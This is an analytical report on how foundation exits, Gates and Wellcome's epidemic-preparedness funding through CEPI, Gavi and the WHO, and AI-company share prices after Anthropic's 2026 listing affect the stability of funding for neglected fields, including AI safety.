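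But a funder that leaves after a critical review gives other donors a reason to stay away. When FTX failed, its grantees were clearly not to blame, and Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for help almost at once. Good Ventures tried to avoid discouraging other donors by stating that its decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, but outsiders may not believe such assurances, or may share its worries about reputation.

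A chosen exit can also be worse timed than one forced by a market crash. A crash has little to do with how much people care about nuclear war, but a strategy review does, because reviewers read the same news as everyone else and a programme with no recent crisis behind it is easy to end. MacArthur decided to leave in a quiet period for nuclear news, although its last payments came after the invasion of Ukraine. Sloan left between the surges in research money that followed SARS and MERS. Their steady giving had made up for other people's neglect, and their exits deepened the trough in funding. On this evidence, a foundation can steady funding for decades and then amplify the cycle in its last three years. Good Ventures doesn't fit the pattern, since interest in digital minds was growing in 2024 and its reasons for leaving were largely personal.

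### Does leaving free money for more neglected work?

Foundations defend exits by arguing that money tied up in old programmes can't go to new ones. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, told Inside Philanthropy that without ending programmes "we won't be able to change with the times". The strongest version of the argument is that a philanthropist should open up a field, hand it to governments or other donors, and then move on to something that nobody is funding.

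Sloan comes closest to this. It entered biosecurity when the US government was not organised to deal with it, and left after federal funding had multiplied. But a government is not an obvious funder for independent critics of its own biodefence budget, or for work on the misuse of research it pays for. GiveWell was looking into the subject in 2013, so it probably thought some needs were still unmet.

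MacArthur argued that it could not reach its goal in nuclear security in time, but did not claim that the field had stopped being neglected. Nuclear security received $130.2 million, the least of the four Big Bets, while climate received $458.7 million. One of the foundation's next large commitments was to local news, alongside 21 other funders. Climate and local news may be excellent causes, but it is hard to call them more neglected than a field with $47 million a year from all private donors. MacArthur's exits from climate and criminal justice also seem easier for other funders to make up for. It used much the same methods in those fields, with long notice, tie-off grants and talks with other donors, and those talks had already brought in new support by the time of Inside Philanthropy's article. Nuclear grantees had few other funders to turn to and described the most acute difficulties.

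In Good Ventures' case, neglect was a reason to stay in the areas it left. Shrimp welfare and digital minds have fewer donors than almost anything it kept, and the foundation acknowledged that it was very likely leaving "significant opportunities for impact on the table". Moskovitz argued that exits free attention and that AI safety deserved more of his. Open Philanthropy more than tripled its spending on technical AI safety research the following year, but it had already been planning to grow, and the exits saved too little money to matter.

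Toma offers a better defence, although she regretted MacArthur's decision. Funders can keep an organisation on what she calls "philanthropic life-support" for years, out of habit or loyalty, as its only donor and without giving it enough to do its work well. Toma, who had closed one such organisation herself, argues that a departure forces them to merge or close and leaves the others room to try something new. But an exit spares the good organisations only if the remaining donors know which grantees are worth saving and have the money to save them. Toma expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" from the nuclear field, and people who can easily find other jobs are usually the first to go.

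## Gates and Wellcome beside governments in epidemic preparedness

MacArthur and Sloan left fields where few other funders could replace them. In epidemic preparedness, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome have stayed while governments have come and gone as funders. Both were paying for infectious disease research long before Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, and both still are. If foundations can steady a field that relies mostly on government money, the effect should be visible here.

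### The cycle in research money

The best yearly record comes from G-FINDER, a survey that asks funders and drug developers what they spend on new vaccines, drugs and tests for diseases that mainly affect poorer countries. The think tank Policy Cures Research, now called Impact Global Health, has published it since 2007. The Gates Foundation, the largest private funder it records, has helped pay for the survey from the beginning (Policy Cures Research, *G-FINDER*), and Open Philanthropy helped pay for the 2024 edition (Impact Global Health, *G-FINDER 2024 Introduction*, 2025). There is no sign that Gates's support for the survey has affected the figures.

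The survey has covered epidemic diseases for a shorter time. Policy Cures Research's *G-FINDER EID R&D scope* explains that the researchers added Ebola with the 2014 figures, and Zika, Lassa fever and several others with the 2015 figures. The combined total therefore rose in 2015 partly because it included more diseases, so it is safer to follow one disease at a time.

Funders spent $178 million on Ebola research in 2014 and $594 million in 2015. By 2018 they were spending about $360 million a year, according to *Keep focus on emerging infections, Disease X*, and the survey's researchers expected a sharp fall as people forgot the outbreak. Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects, received $6 million in 2015, a few months before it became an international emergency. Its funding rose and then fell with the number of cases, and developers paused their vaccine trials. This account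 of Zika comes from *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, an Africa.com article summarising Impact Global Health's review of the decade.

Covid-19 funding followed the same course on a much larger scale. Coronavirus research received $41 million in 2018. Funders then put more than $14 billion into it between 2020 and 2022, according to Devex's *The pipeline for pandemic products is bare*. The yearly average was more than 100 times the 2018 figure. Little of the surge reached other dangerous viruses. The nine other diseases on the World Health Organization's priority list received a combined $1.7 billion in 2019–22, according to Devex's *The 100 Days Mission has a loooong way to go*.

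The fall in funding after Covid-19 is clearest in the total for global health research, which also includes neglected diseases such as malaria. That total peaked at $14.3 billion in 2021 and had dropped to just over $8 billion by 2024, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa*. Spending on neglected diseases declined only gently over those years, so the drop in epidemic research alone was almost certainly steeper than the 43% drop in the table.

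| Research on | Before | Peak | After | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola | $178 million (2014) | $594 million (2015) | about $360 million (2018) | 39% |
| Coronaviruses | $41 million (2018) | over $4.5 billion a year (2020–22) | – | – |
| All global health | – | $14.3 billion (2021) | just over $8 billion (2024) | 43% |

Governments cut health and research budgets further in 2025, and a January 2026 report by the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) found that the cuts had disrupted development work. IPPS campaigns for vaccines, tests and treatments to be ready within 100 days of a new threat. Health Policy Watch covers the report in *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness*. IPPS's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* reports that funding has declined for most of the diseases it follows and that the whole effort still relies on American money.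 In a volume of the reference series Disease Control Priorities, Madhav, Mazet and colleagues conclude that the cycle of panic and neglect has outlasted Covid-19, and that fatigue with the subject and misinformation have made it worse.

### How much of the swing was private

Governments caused most of the swing. Medical Xpress (2015) reported the survey's first count of Ebola funding for 2014 as $165 million, which the researchers later revised to $178 million. The US government gave $101 million, or 86% of all public funding, so public funders together gave about $117 million. That leaves at most $48 million of the first count for companies and foundations combined. The private share looks even smaller over a longer period. Funders committed about $1 billion to research on Ebola and the related Marburg virus between 1997 and April 2015, with 73% coming from public bodies and about 6% from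 philanthropies. Of that total, 42% came in 2014 and the first months of 2015.

The foundations' spending also rose during epidemics. The Gates Foundation promised $50 million for the Ebola emergency in September 2014, and by early 2022 it had committed more than $2 billion to Covid-19, though much of that was not for research. But no foundation could have increased its coronavirus research a hundredfold, as governments did. The Gates Foundation was spending between $5 billion and $7 billion a year on all its programs, from malaria to American schools, and an extra billion for one disease would have had to come from other programs or the endowment.

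Neglected diseases give a cleaner comparison of the Gates Foundation with governments. In 2023, governments and companies both spent substantially less on research into these diseases. Philanthropic funding rose by $125 million, or 16%, to $929 million, its highest since 2008, and made up for most of the loss, according to Impact Global Health's *G-FINDER 2024 Executive summary* (2025). The Gates Foundation gave 83% of that money (Impact Global Health, *Smart Decisions*, 2025), or about $770 million. Wellcome and all other foundations together gave at most about $160 million.

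The total that year was around $4 billion, so the other funders cut their spending by roughly 4% while philanthropists raised theirs by 16%. The Gates Foundation's money therefore varied more than the other funders' money, but it steadied the field because it moved in the opposite direction. It is unclear whether anyone intended this. Impact Global Health calls the increase a rebound, which suggests that philanthropic money had fallen shortly before, and a single large grant can change a foundation's total by this much. The next year, funding for neglected diseases fell by nearly $97 million, its third fall in a row.

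### A vaccine fund for the quiet years

When Ebola reached West Africa's cities in 2014, a promising vaccine existed. Canadian government scientists had designed it about ten years earlier and it had protected monkeys, but nobody had paid to test it properly in people. In mid-2015, a trial in Guinea showed that it worked, but by then the outbreak had killed more than 11,000 people and was nearly over. That July, the vaccine scientists Stanley Plotkin and Adel Mahmoud and Wellcome's then director, Jeremy Farrar, proposed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* a global fund of about $2 billion to take vaccines like this one through early trials before anyone needed them.

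The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) grew out of that proposal. Norway, Germany, Japan and India founded it in January 2017 with the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the World Economic Forum. The founding donors pledged $460 million. Japan pledged about $125 million, Norway about $120 million, and Germany an initial $10 million or so for one year. Gates and Wellcome each pledged $100 million over five years, which together made up 43% of the total.

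CEPI pays companies and universities to develop vaccines against a short list of viruses, which at first were MERS, Lassa and Nipah. It invites applications, supports the best candidates through animal tests and early human trials, and pays for a stock of doses. The final trial usually has to wait for an outbreak, because too few people are exposed at other times to show whether the vaccine protects them. If the earlier steps are complete, that trial can start within weeks instead of months.

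CEPI also invests in vaccine platforms, which are methods that scientists can adapt to a new virus by changing one component. In 2018 it funded Oxford to develop a MERS vaccine using one such method, and two years later the Oxford team used the same method against Covid-19. This is probably the best argument for spending between epidemics, because the money helped against a disease that nobody had yet seen.

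Such work takes longer than a government budget cycle, so CEPI holds a replenishment every five years to ask donors for multi-year pledges. Donors pay in instalments, and CEPI can sign contracts with developers based on the pledges.

| | Founding round | CEPI 2.0 | CEPI 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2017–21 | 2022–26 | 2027–31 |
| Sought | $1 billion | $3.5 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Result at the launch event | $460 million | about $1.5 billion | round still open |
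| Gates pledge | $100 million | $150 million | no new sum announced by September 2026 |
| Wellcome pledge | $100 million | $150 million | no new sum announced by September 2026 |
| Share of both | 43% | about 20% | not yet known |

The two foundations raised their pledges by half between the first round and the second, or by about 30% after inflation, although the worst pandemic in a century had happened in between. Governments nearly quadrupled theirs, from $260 million to roughly $1 billion, if the second-round total of $1.5 billion includes $236 million left over from CEPI's Covid-19 work, as it seems to. The foundations' share therefore halved even though they gave more. In CEPI, at least, the foundations' funding has changed less than governments' has.

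The third round is a test of what happens to funding once attention fades. CEPI had $1.1 billion of the $3.6 billion before it began fundraising, according to Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*. Part of this was earlier money from Gates and Wellcome, carried over for vaccine programmes already under way, and the rest came from early pledges. The foundations are therefore helping to pay for CEPI 3.0 even without a new pledge. In May 2026 the European Union committed €73.7 million and Singapore $12 million (CEPI, 2026). Norway, the United Kingdom and Ethiopia followed in September with a combined $240 million (CEPI, 2026). These pledges total about $340 million, or about 13% of the $2.5 billion still needed.

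The United Kingdom pledged £160 million in 2022 and up to £100 million in 2026, a cut of at least 37.5% before inflation. It made the new pledge during the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By 13 September the outbreak had more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). An alarming outbreak in another country evidently doesn't guarantee a surge in funding from rich governments, at least when their aid budgets are shrinking.

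The outbreak also reveals a weakness in what earlier funding surges paid for. Scientists identified its cause, Bundibugyo virus, in 2007, but the surge after 2014 produced two vaccines, both against the Zaire species, which had caused the West African outbreak. CEPI is now supporting five candidates against Bundibugyo virus. It plausibly credits its speed to earlier investments in platforms and research networks, but nearly ten years after CEPI's founding, no candidate against this virus was ready for a final trial.

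### Does a private pledge bring governments in?

People who run pooled funds often ask a foundation to pledge first because it can decide in a few months, without a parliament's approval. An early pledge also assures ministers that someone else has examined the plan and that they won't be paying alone, which can lead governments to give more than they otherwise would.

The early pledges in CEPI's second round seem to show this tactic working. In January 2022, two months before the replenishment conference, the two foundations jointly announced $300 million, and Wellcome published their statement with a call for world leaders to add their support. The United Kingdom then pledged the equivalent of $211 million and Japan $300 million. CEPI already had more than $1 billion when the conference opened, according to Devex's *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment*.

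But the British government was hosting the conference and could hardly have come without a pledge, and Japan had been a founding donor. Both would probably have given something anyway, so the foundations can claim at most to have increased the pledges or sped them up. The round also raised less than half its target. Several governments pledged for less than the full five years, and CEPI hoped they would extend their support later. The conference took place in March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, when ministers had other demands on their budgets.

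That timing shows a disadvantage of replenishments. A five-year pledge protects an organisation between rounds, much as a smoothing rule protects a foundation's grantees. But when most pledges end together, five years of money depends on how interested governments are in a single year. Foundations could reduce that risk by pledging on a different timetable from governments, so that some money was in place when a round went badly. Gates and Wellcome have mostly pledged to CEPI on the same five-year schedule as everyone else, although their carried-over money now has a similar effect to staggered pledges.

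Gavi, which buys vaccines for children in poorer countries, gives stronger evidence. The Gates Foundation started it with $750 million in 1999, and governments later came to supply most of the money. Gavi also requires recipient countries to pay a growing share of their vaccine costs as they become richer. Gavi reports that at its June 2025 replenishment, Indonesia, once a recipient, pledged $13 million as a donor, and Ghana's president said he hoped his country would no longer need Gavi by 2030. The payment rule that came with the private money may have done more to draw governments in than the first pledge did.

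The World Bank's Pandemic Fund shows how much governments give when foundations contribute very little. In 2021 a G20 panel called for an international fund of $10 billion a year to prepare for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund opened in November 2022 with about $1.4 billion, meant to last several years. Gates gave about $15 million and Wellcome about $12 million, together about 2% of the total. The fund asked for another $2 billion in 2024, and by that autumn donors had pledged nearly $1 billion. Around two-thirds of this was a US pledge of up to $667 million, which the Trump administration inherited a few months later.

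The Pandemic Fund was probably never going to raise $10 billion a year, because a fund that pays for laboratories and disease surveillance in poor countries has few champions in rich ones. That is a more likely explanation for the shortfall than governments holding back for lack of a serious private pledge. CEPI could at least offer its donors vaccines that their own citizens might need. The Pandemic Fund says that its first $885 million in grants drew in about $6 billion more from other sources. That figure probably overstates the fund's effect, because it includes money from recipient governments and development banks, and they would have spent some of it on health anyway.

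### Do governments lean on private money?

Crowding out is hard to prove. In a 2010 paper in *The Lancet*, Chunling Lu and colleagues compared health aid with government health spending across developing countries from 1995 to 2006. They estimated that for each dollar of aid a government received, it cut its own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14. When aid went to charities instead, governments spent more of their own money on health.

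Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid re-examined the same question in *PLOS Medicine* in 2012. They found that the estimate was not robust, because it depended heavily on unreliable data and a few extreme observations. Even with clean data, aid and cuts could appear together without either causing the other, because donors send aid to countries whose governments are in trouble, and such governments cut health budgets.

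In a 2014 paper in *Health Economics*, Joseph Dieleman and Michael Hanlon found that governments reduced their own spending as aid increased but did not raise it again when aid declined. If they are right, a temporary donor does more harm than no donor. The finding fits what happened to disease surveillance in East Africa when American money ended.

These studies mostly measure foreign governments' aid to poorer ones, so they provide little evidence on whether rich governments give less because of the Gates Foundation, and the other evidence is indirect. Governments supplied 63% of neglected-disease research money in 2023, the lowest share in the survey's history, while the Gates Foundation's share rose. Governments could have been relying on the foundation, or they could equally have been cutting for their own reasons while the foundation chose to fill part of the gap. The second explanation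 is more likely because several rich countries cut their aid budgets at once, and their finance ministries were trying to reduce all spending abroad, including on programmes that Gates does not support.

Gavi's 2025 funding round followed the same pattern. The United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and the Gates Foundation had together provided 65% of Gavi's money since it began, according to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. The Trump administration said it would stop paying, and the other donors did not fill the gap. Gavi raised a little over $9 billion against a target of $11.9 billion. The Gates Foundation pledged $1.6 billion, the same as five years earlier, which will buy less this time because of inflation.

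A large private donor seems to affect what poor countries spend on their own health systems more than it affects what rich countries give to international funds. A dollar of aid to a health ministry can replace a dollar the ministry would have spent on the same clinics. A Gates pledge to CEPI replaces British money only if British ministers had a fixed total in mind for CEPI, and they have never agreed on one.

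### Vaccines first, treatments later

Critics of the two foundations worry more about which research gets done than about the amounts. Vaccines have received the most research money for epidemic threats, and fewer treatments are approved or in trials, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission Scorecard Report*. Almost every disease on the priority list except Covid-19 and the Zaire species of Ebola still has no approved product of any kind. The G-FINDER team's 2020 report, covering 2014 to 2018, had already called for funding that was less reactive, less focused on vaccines and drawn from more funders, according to Research Professional News' *Emerging disease R&D rose in recent years but still left world ill-prepared*. In its own announcement, Policy Cures Research also called for more consistent and diversified funding.

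Gates and Wellcome helped to create this imbalance, since CEPI, the institution they did most to found, works on vaccines. Doctors in an outbreak also need drugs for people who are already infected, and a vaccine that arrives six months later does not help those patients. Smaller funders that care about treatments have no equivalent of CEPI to give to, which makes the imbalance harder to correct.

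The foundations can answer that vaccines protect many people at low cost and that they have paid for treatments too. In March 2020 they and Mastercard's charitable fund put up $125 million for an accelerator to find Covid-19 drugs. Many others also prefer vaccines, including the US government, which dominates epidemic research and invested heavily in vaccines in 2020. Without foundations, the field would probably have spent even more on a vaccine for the last outbreak, because voters ask for that. Still, the accelerator was an emergency response, whereas the permanent institution was for vaccines.

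Concentration also has a drawback that dollar figures don't show. Farrar left Wellcome to become the World Health Organization's chief scientist in 2023, and John-Arne Røttingen, who ran CEPI in its first months, now leads Wellcome. Such moves help people cooperate quickly, but they also mean that the same small group advises the funders, runs the institutions and judges whether those institutions are working.

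### The World Health Organization after the American withdrawal

The World Health Organization (WHO) has long depended on a few donors. Compulsory dues from member states cover only a small part of its budget, and the rest comes from voluntary gifts that donors usually restrict to particular programmes. In 2022–23 the United States gave about $1.3 billion, and the Gates Foundation gave about $830 million, roughly a tenth of the WHO's income. The United States left in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. If it had supplied 16% of the WHO's income and all other contributions stayed the same, the Gates Foundation's share would rise to about 12%.

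A WHO programme that the Gates Foundation dislikes may go without money. Much of the foundation's money has gone to eradicating polio, and the WHO cannot move restricted money to epidemic surveillance when an outbreak starts. Only governments vote on the WHO's policies, but providing a tenth of its income, with conditions attached, can give a funder more influence than a vote would. A private foundation also answers to no electorate, so nobody outside it can remove its leaders for choosing badly.

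Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, conceded in his 2023 annual letter that the foundation has access and influence that most others lack, and said it would keep using them where it saw solutions that save lives. When the American cuts began in 2025, its representatives instead stressed that no foundation or group of foundations could replace the money, staff and expertise of the US government. Both statements seem correct, since the foundation can shape what an underfunded organisation works on but can't make up for the shortfall.

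The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. Its members also agreed in 2025 to raise their dues by 20%, but the increase was far smaller than the gap left by the United States. Dues are the closest thing the WHO has to a remedy for dependence on any single donor, because every member government pays them and the WHO can spend them as it chooses.

### Two foundations with different ends

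Wellcome, which plans to operate for the long term, said in 2022 that it would spend £16 billion over the following ten years. That is a little over 4% a year of its investments, which were then worth about £38 billion. The commitment makes total spending predictable for researchers, but it doesn't protect epidemic work. The trustees can move money between infectious disease and Wellcome's two other main health challenges, mental health and the effects of climate change on health, without changing the total.

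In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would close on 31 December 2045, after giving away about $200 billion, twice what it gave in its first 25 years. Its rules had previously allowed it to continue for 20 years after its founders' deaths. The foundation had about $77 billion then and spends about $9 billion a year, close to 12%, so it depends on further gifts from Gates's own fortune. Gates argues that there are too many urgent problems to keep the money for later, and that other rich people will deal with later ones.

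The Gates Foundation's plan to spend everything makes it a stronger counterweight to governments over the next two decades than a perpetual foundation of the same size could be. It has less reason to protect its endowment after a market fall, so it can afford to keep grants steady through a bad year or two. The commitment depends on Bill Gates keeping both his fortune and his interest in the work.

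The 2045 date gives far more notice than the three years MacArthur gave in nuclear security, but few other donors could replace Gates. On the 2023 figures for neglected diseases, it supplies a little under a fifth of all research money. To replace that, every other funder would have to give nearly a quarter more, or other philanthropists alone would have to give about six times what they give now. A careful foundation would reduce its share well before 2045, perhaps by asking governments to take over one programme at a time, as Gavi does with vaccine costs. If Gates waits until the 2040s, institutions like CEPI and the WHO could lose its money at the low point of a funding cycle, as biosecurity lost Sloan's.

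### Floors

Research spending on global health fell by roughly $6 billion a year between 2021 and 2024. Filling that gap would take about two-thirds of the Gates Foundation's budget. Wellcome's total budget, about £1.6 billion a year, is far too small to cover it. Neither foundation can keep total epidemic funding level.

Gates and Wellcome can steady one institution's funding for much less than it would take to steady a whole field's. In CEPI's second round they pledged $60 million a year between them, less than 1% of what the world spent on global health research in 2024. Suppose governments spend 3,000 on a field in an outbreak year and 300 in the quiet year after it, while foundations spend 60 in both. The field's total falls by 88%, compared with 90% without the foundations. If one institution receives all of the foundations' money and 3% of what governments spend, its income falls by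 54%, from 150 to 69. Without the foundations it would fall from 90 to 9, and the institution would probably close.

Steady funding that is small relative to total spending can therefore decide whether an organisation survives, if it goes to an area that governments neglect between epidemics. Emergency money is also much more useful to an organisation that already exists. Because of its steady funding, CEPI already had staff, contracts with developers and partly tested methods in January 2020. It began funding Covid-19 vaccines within weeks of learning the virus's genetic sequence, while most governments were still deciding what to do.

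A minimum level of private funding has a weakness, because the institution it sustains will tend to reflect its funders' priorities. CEPI, whose purpose is vaccines, survived the quiet years. Nobody kept a similar institution going for treatments, and when the Bundibugyo outbreak began in 2026, doctors had no approved drug or vaccine against the virus.

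## Safety money that depends on the share prices of AI companies

Donors to AI safety get much of their money from the companies whose products worry them, and far more may follow. They get richer when investors expect AI to advance quickly and pay more for shares in these companies, and poorer when investors lose confidence, whether or not AI has become any safer. By contrast, the fortunes that Bill Gates made from software and Henry Wellcome made from medicines, which both fund health work, don't change much when an epidemic begins.

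### How a share becomes a grant

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became the first leading AI developer to list on a stock exchange. It sold shares at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and many of its 5,300 employees own shares, and some of them have promised to give away part of their wealth. Spear's cites a Financial Times count of more than 60 current and former employees who have pledged 10% to charity.

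Before any of this money reaches a research group, the owner must be free to sell the shares. People who held shares before a listing usually sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period. Anthropic's lock-ups end in stages. Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* reports that up to 315 million shares were free on the first day, with up to 303 million more to follow on 15 December and further releases over the next 12 months. Many employees cannot sell or even give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to an Associated Press story that KSL carried. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, each sold more than $280 million of shares the day after the debut.

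A lock-up delays funding but doesn't make it steadier, because an employee who wants to exchange Anthropic shares for safer assets has to hold the shares through what may be their most volatile year.

Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own, and about half of the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Many of these gifts go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors can recommend grants later. Donors get the tax deduction immediately, but no US law sets a deadline for the money to reach a working charity. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that Anthropic's employees could have up to $60 billion in such accounts after the listing.

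These accounts can protect donations from a later fall in Anthropic's share price by selling the shares when they arrive and holding cash or bonds. If the donor asks to keep the shares, the money is as exposed as before. Many employees may well want to keep them. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported early in 2026 that would-be buyers were struggling to find staff willing to sell.

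People with full-time jobs at an AI company have little time for the last step, choosing grantees, so many will rely on advisers. Transformer predicts that Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation will benefit. All three already appear in Manifund's table of AI safety funders, so much of the new money may reach the field through grantmakers who already work there.

The risk that grantees will have to return money is much smaller than it was in 2022. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens and wrote about the coming donations, pointed out that nobody could claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if the whole industry collapsed. A grantee might still lose next year's grant.

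### What a pledge is worth from week to week

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge is voluntary and no court could enforce it. Its value depends almost entirely on one share price:

| When | Basis | Value of the 80% pledge |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Private valuation of $380 billion | $38 billion |
| Mid-2026 | Forbes estimates of the founders' wealth | $87 billion |
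| 19 November | Listing price, $83 | $112 billion |
| 25 November | Lowest price so far, $73.85 | about $100 billion |
| 4 December | $126 | about $170 billion |

The last two rows are the $112 billion scaled by the share price, ignoring the few shares the founders have sold. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $97.17. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reported that they fell below $83 on 24 November, during a sell-off in which Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had its worst week since 2008. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported a new record on 3 December, and MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* gives a price of $126 for the next day.

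The pledge gained about $70 billion in value in nine days, nearly 40 times what Manifund expected all the main funders to give to AI safety in 2026. Hardly any of this can have reached grantees yet, because most of the shares are still in lock-up. But a donor who bases a giving budget on the current value of their shares would have set very different budgets at the start and end of that period.

### Two companies' own charities

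Anthropic also plans to give as a company. In *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October 2026, it committed 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. According to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, which Anthropic had not disclosed when it announced the fund.

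This amplifies a rise in the company's value, whereas a smoothing rule would dampen it. Suppose the company is worth 100 at the baseline, so the fund's 5% is worth 5. If the company's value rises to 150 and the board adds 2%, the fund holds 7% of 150, or 10.5, so a 50% rise in the share price has more than doubled the fund. Anthropic has not explained whether the fund would return any shares after a fall. If it keeps them, its percentage loss will be no larger than other shareholders'.

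The fund will be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so the 5% minimum payout for private foundations won't apply. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts. Its main example of how it might spend the money is helping workers who lose out to AI, and it plans to keep its own safety research inside the company. Independent safety groups may therefore receive little of this money.

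According to AI Coachella Valley (2026), the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit from which OpenAI grew, owns about 26% of the company, a stake worth roughly $220 billion at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation promised $25 billion, with no deadline, for health research and what it calls AI resilience, meaning protection against the harms AI could cause. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 is about 0.1% of the foundation's stake.

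If the OpenAI Foundation spent $250 million a year, the share price would have almost no effect on what it could afford. After an 80% fall, its OpenAI shares would still be worth about $44 billion, enough to cover that spending for more than a century if it could find buyers for them. Its grants depend on what its board wants to fund, and most of the board's members also sit on OpenAI's board. They may not want to fund research hostile to the company in a year when it is in trouble.

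### Forecasts of $40 billion a year

Two widely circulated forecasts of the coming money cover giving to all causes, not only AI safety. In a blog post in May 2026, Ransohoff put the increase in intended giving at between $37 billion and $100 billion a year. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Semafor in September that he expected about $40 billion a year. Stan reports that Berger compared this to four or five Gates Foundations. Berger's forecast assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, but OpenAI had not done so by early December.

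The closeness of the two figures is only weak evidence that they are accurate. Coefficient links to Ransohoff's post in its own call for proposals, so Berger's figure is probably not independent of Ransohoff's. Both also measure intended giving, and philanthropists have a poor record of following through. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Ben Morton Wright, who runs a philanthropy consultancy, told Spear's that he was in the middle of it all and saw no hard evidence of billions going to big problems.

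If 5% of Berger's $40 billion a year went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than all 13 funders in Manifund's table combined expected to give in 2026. But no one can reliably predict the percentage. Effective altruist donors divide their giving among global health, animal welfare and threats to humanity, and at least one of Anthropic's co-founders plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

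Coefficient Giving is already spending on the assumption that new donors will come. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) describes its increased giving in global health as a temporary surge, partly "to smooth funding" until the new money arrives and partly to build organisations that can spend it. This is sensible if Coefficient knows when the money will arrive. If the new donors are late or give less than expected, the surge will end without enough money to replace it, and Coefficient will have enlarged the funding swing it was trying to reduce.

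### Many donors, one industry

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a research charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Having more funders reduces that risk only if their wealth depends on different things. Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the three private donors who did most to build AI safety, were also early investors in Anthropic, according to a forum thread (which includes the post *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*). Tallinn has described his policy as roughly investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

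Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit personally, according to a New York Times report cited by the Associated Press. They have not named the nonprofit. If it pays for grants, a rise or fall in Anthropic's share price still affects the grantees. Much of the couple's other wealth came from Meta, which also spends heavily on AI.

Coefficient receives shares when it invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. In October 2026 it decided to give these shares, as it receives them, to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies that Coefficient funds. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that the aim is to keep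 Coefficient's work on AI policy credibly independent. The shares won't produce cash for some time. The arrangement also makes AI safety a little less dependent on AI companies, though only for shares from these investments.

Under the variance formula, if budgets are unrelated and each varies by 40%, the arrival of new funders reduces the variation in the field's total from 29% in 2025 to 23% in 2026. If every pair of budgets in 2026 instead has a correlation of 0.5 because the donors hold similar assets, the total varies by 33%, more than in 2025, when funding was more concentrated. A correlation of about 0.3 would be enough to cancel the reduction from the new funders.

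Employees with accounts full of Anthropic stock are the extreme case. A hundred of them count as a hundred funders in the sum of squared funding shares, but in a bad year for Anthropic they would behave much like a single funder.

AI shares do not always move together, however. On 23 November, Nvidia's shares rose by nearly 30% after the company brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive, while Anthropic's kept falling. Donors who hold shares in several AI companies are therefore somewhat safer than donors who hold shares in one, though the difference would probably shrink in a crash, when investors tend to sell everything connected with AI at once.

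### An 80% fall

In his questions for a strategy meeting in October 2026, Chen asked how likely it was that Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals would lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter, who is generally optimistic about these companies, thought the chance was "not that low" and would have guessed higher than the 10% Claude had suggested. These are hunches, but a 10% chance is high enough to plan for.

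The effect of such a fall on grants would depend on how much of each funder's wealth is in AI shares, and most of that information is not public. The table below applies the fall to the expected 2026 budgets, in millions of dollars. It assumes that the OpenAI Foundation holds only AI shares, and that every other funder, or the donors behind it, has a quarter of its wealth in AI shares in the low case and three quarters in the high case. It also assumes that budgets fall in proportion to wealth and that other assets keep their value.

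| Funder | Expected 2026 | After the fall, low exposure | After the fall, high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 800 | 400 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 50 | 50 |
| Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and Lightcone Commons | 445 | 356 | 178 |
| Seven other funders | 157 | 126 | 63 |
| Total | 1,852 | 1,332 | 691 |
| Change | | −28% | −63% |

Even the high case leaves more than the $566 million these funders gave in 2025. Funding would return to about its level of a year earlier, but the field would have the staff and offices it had added since.

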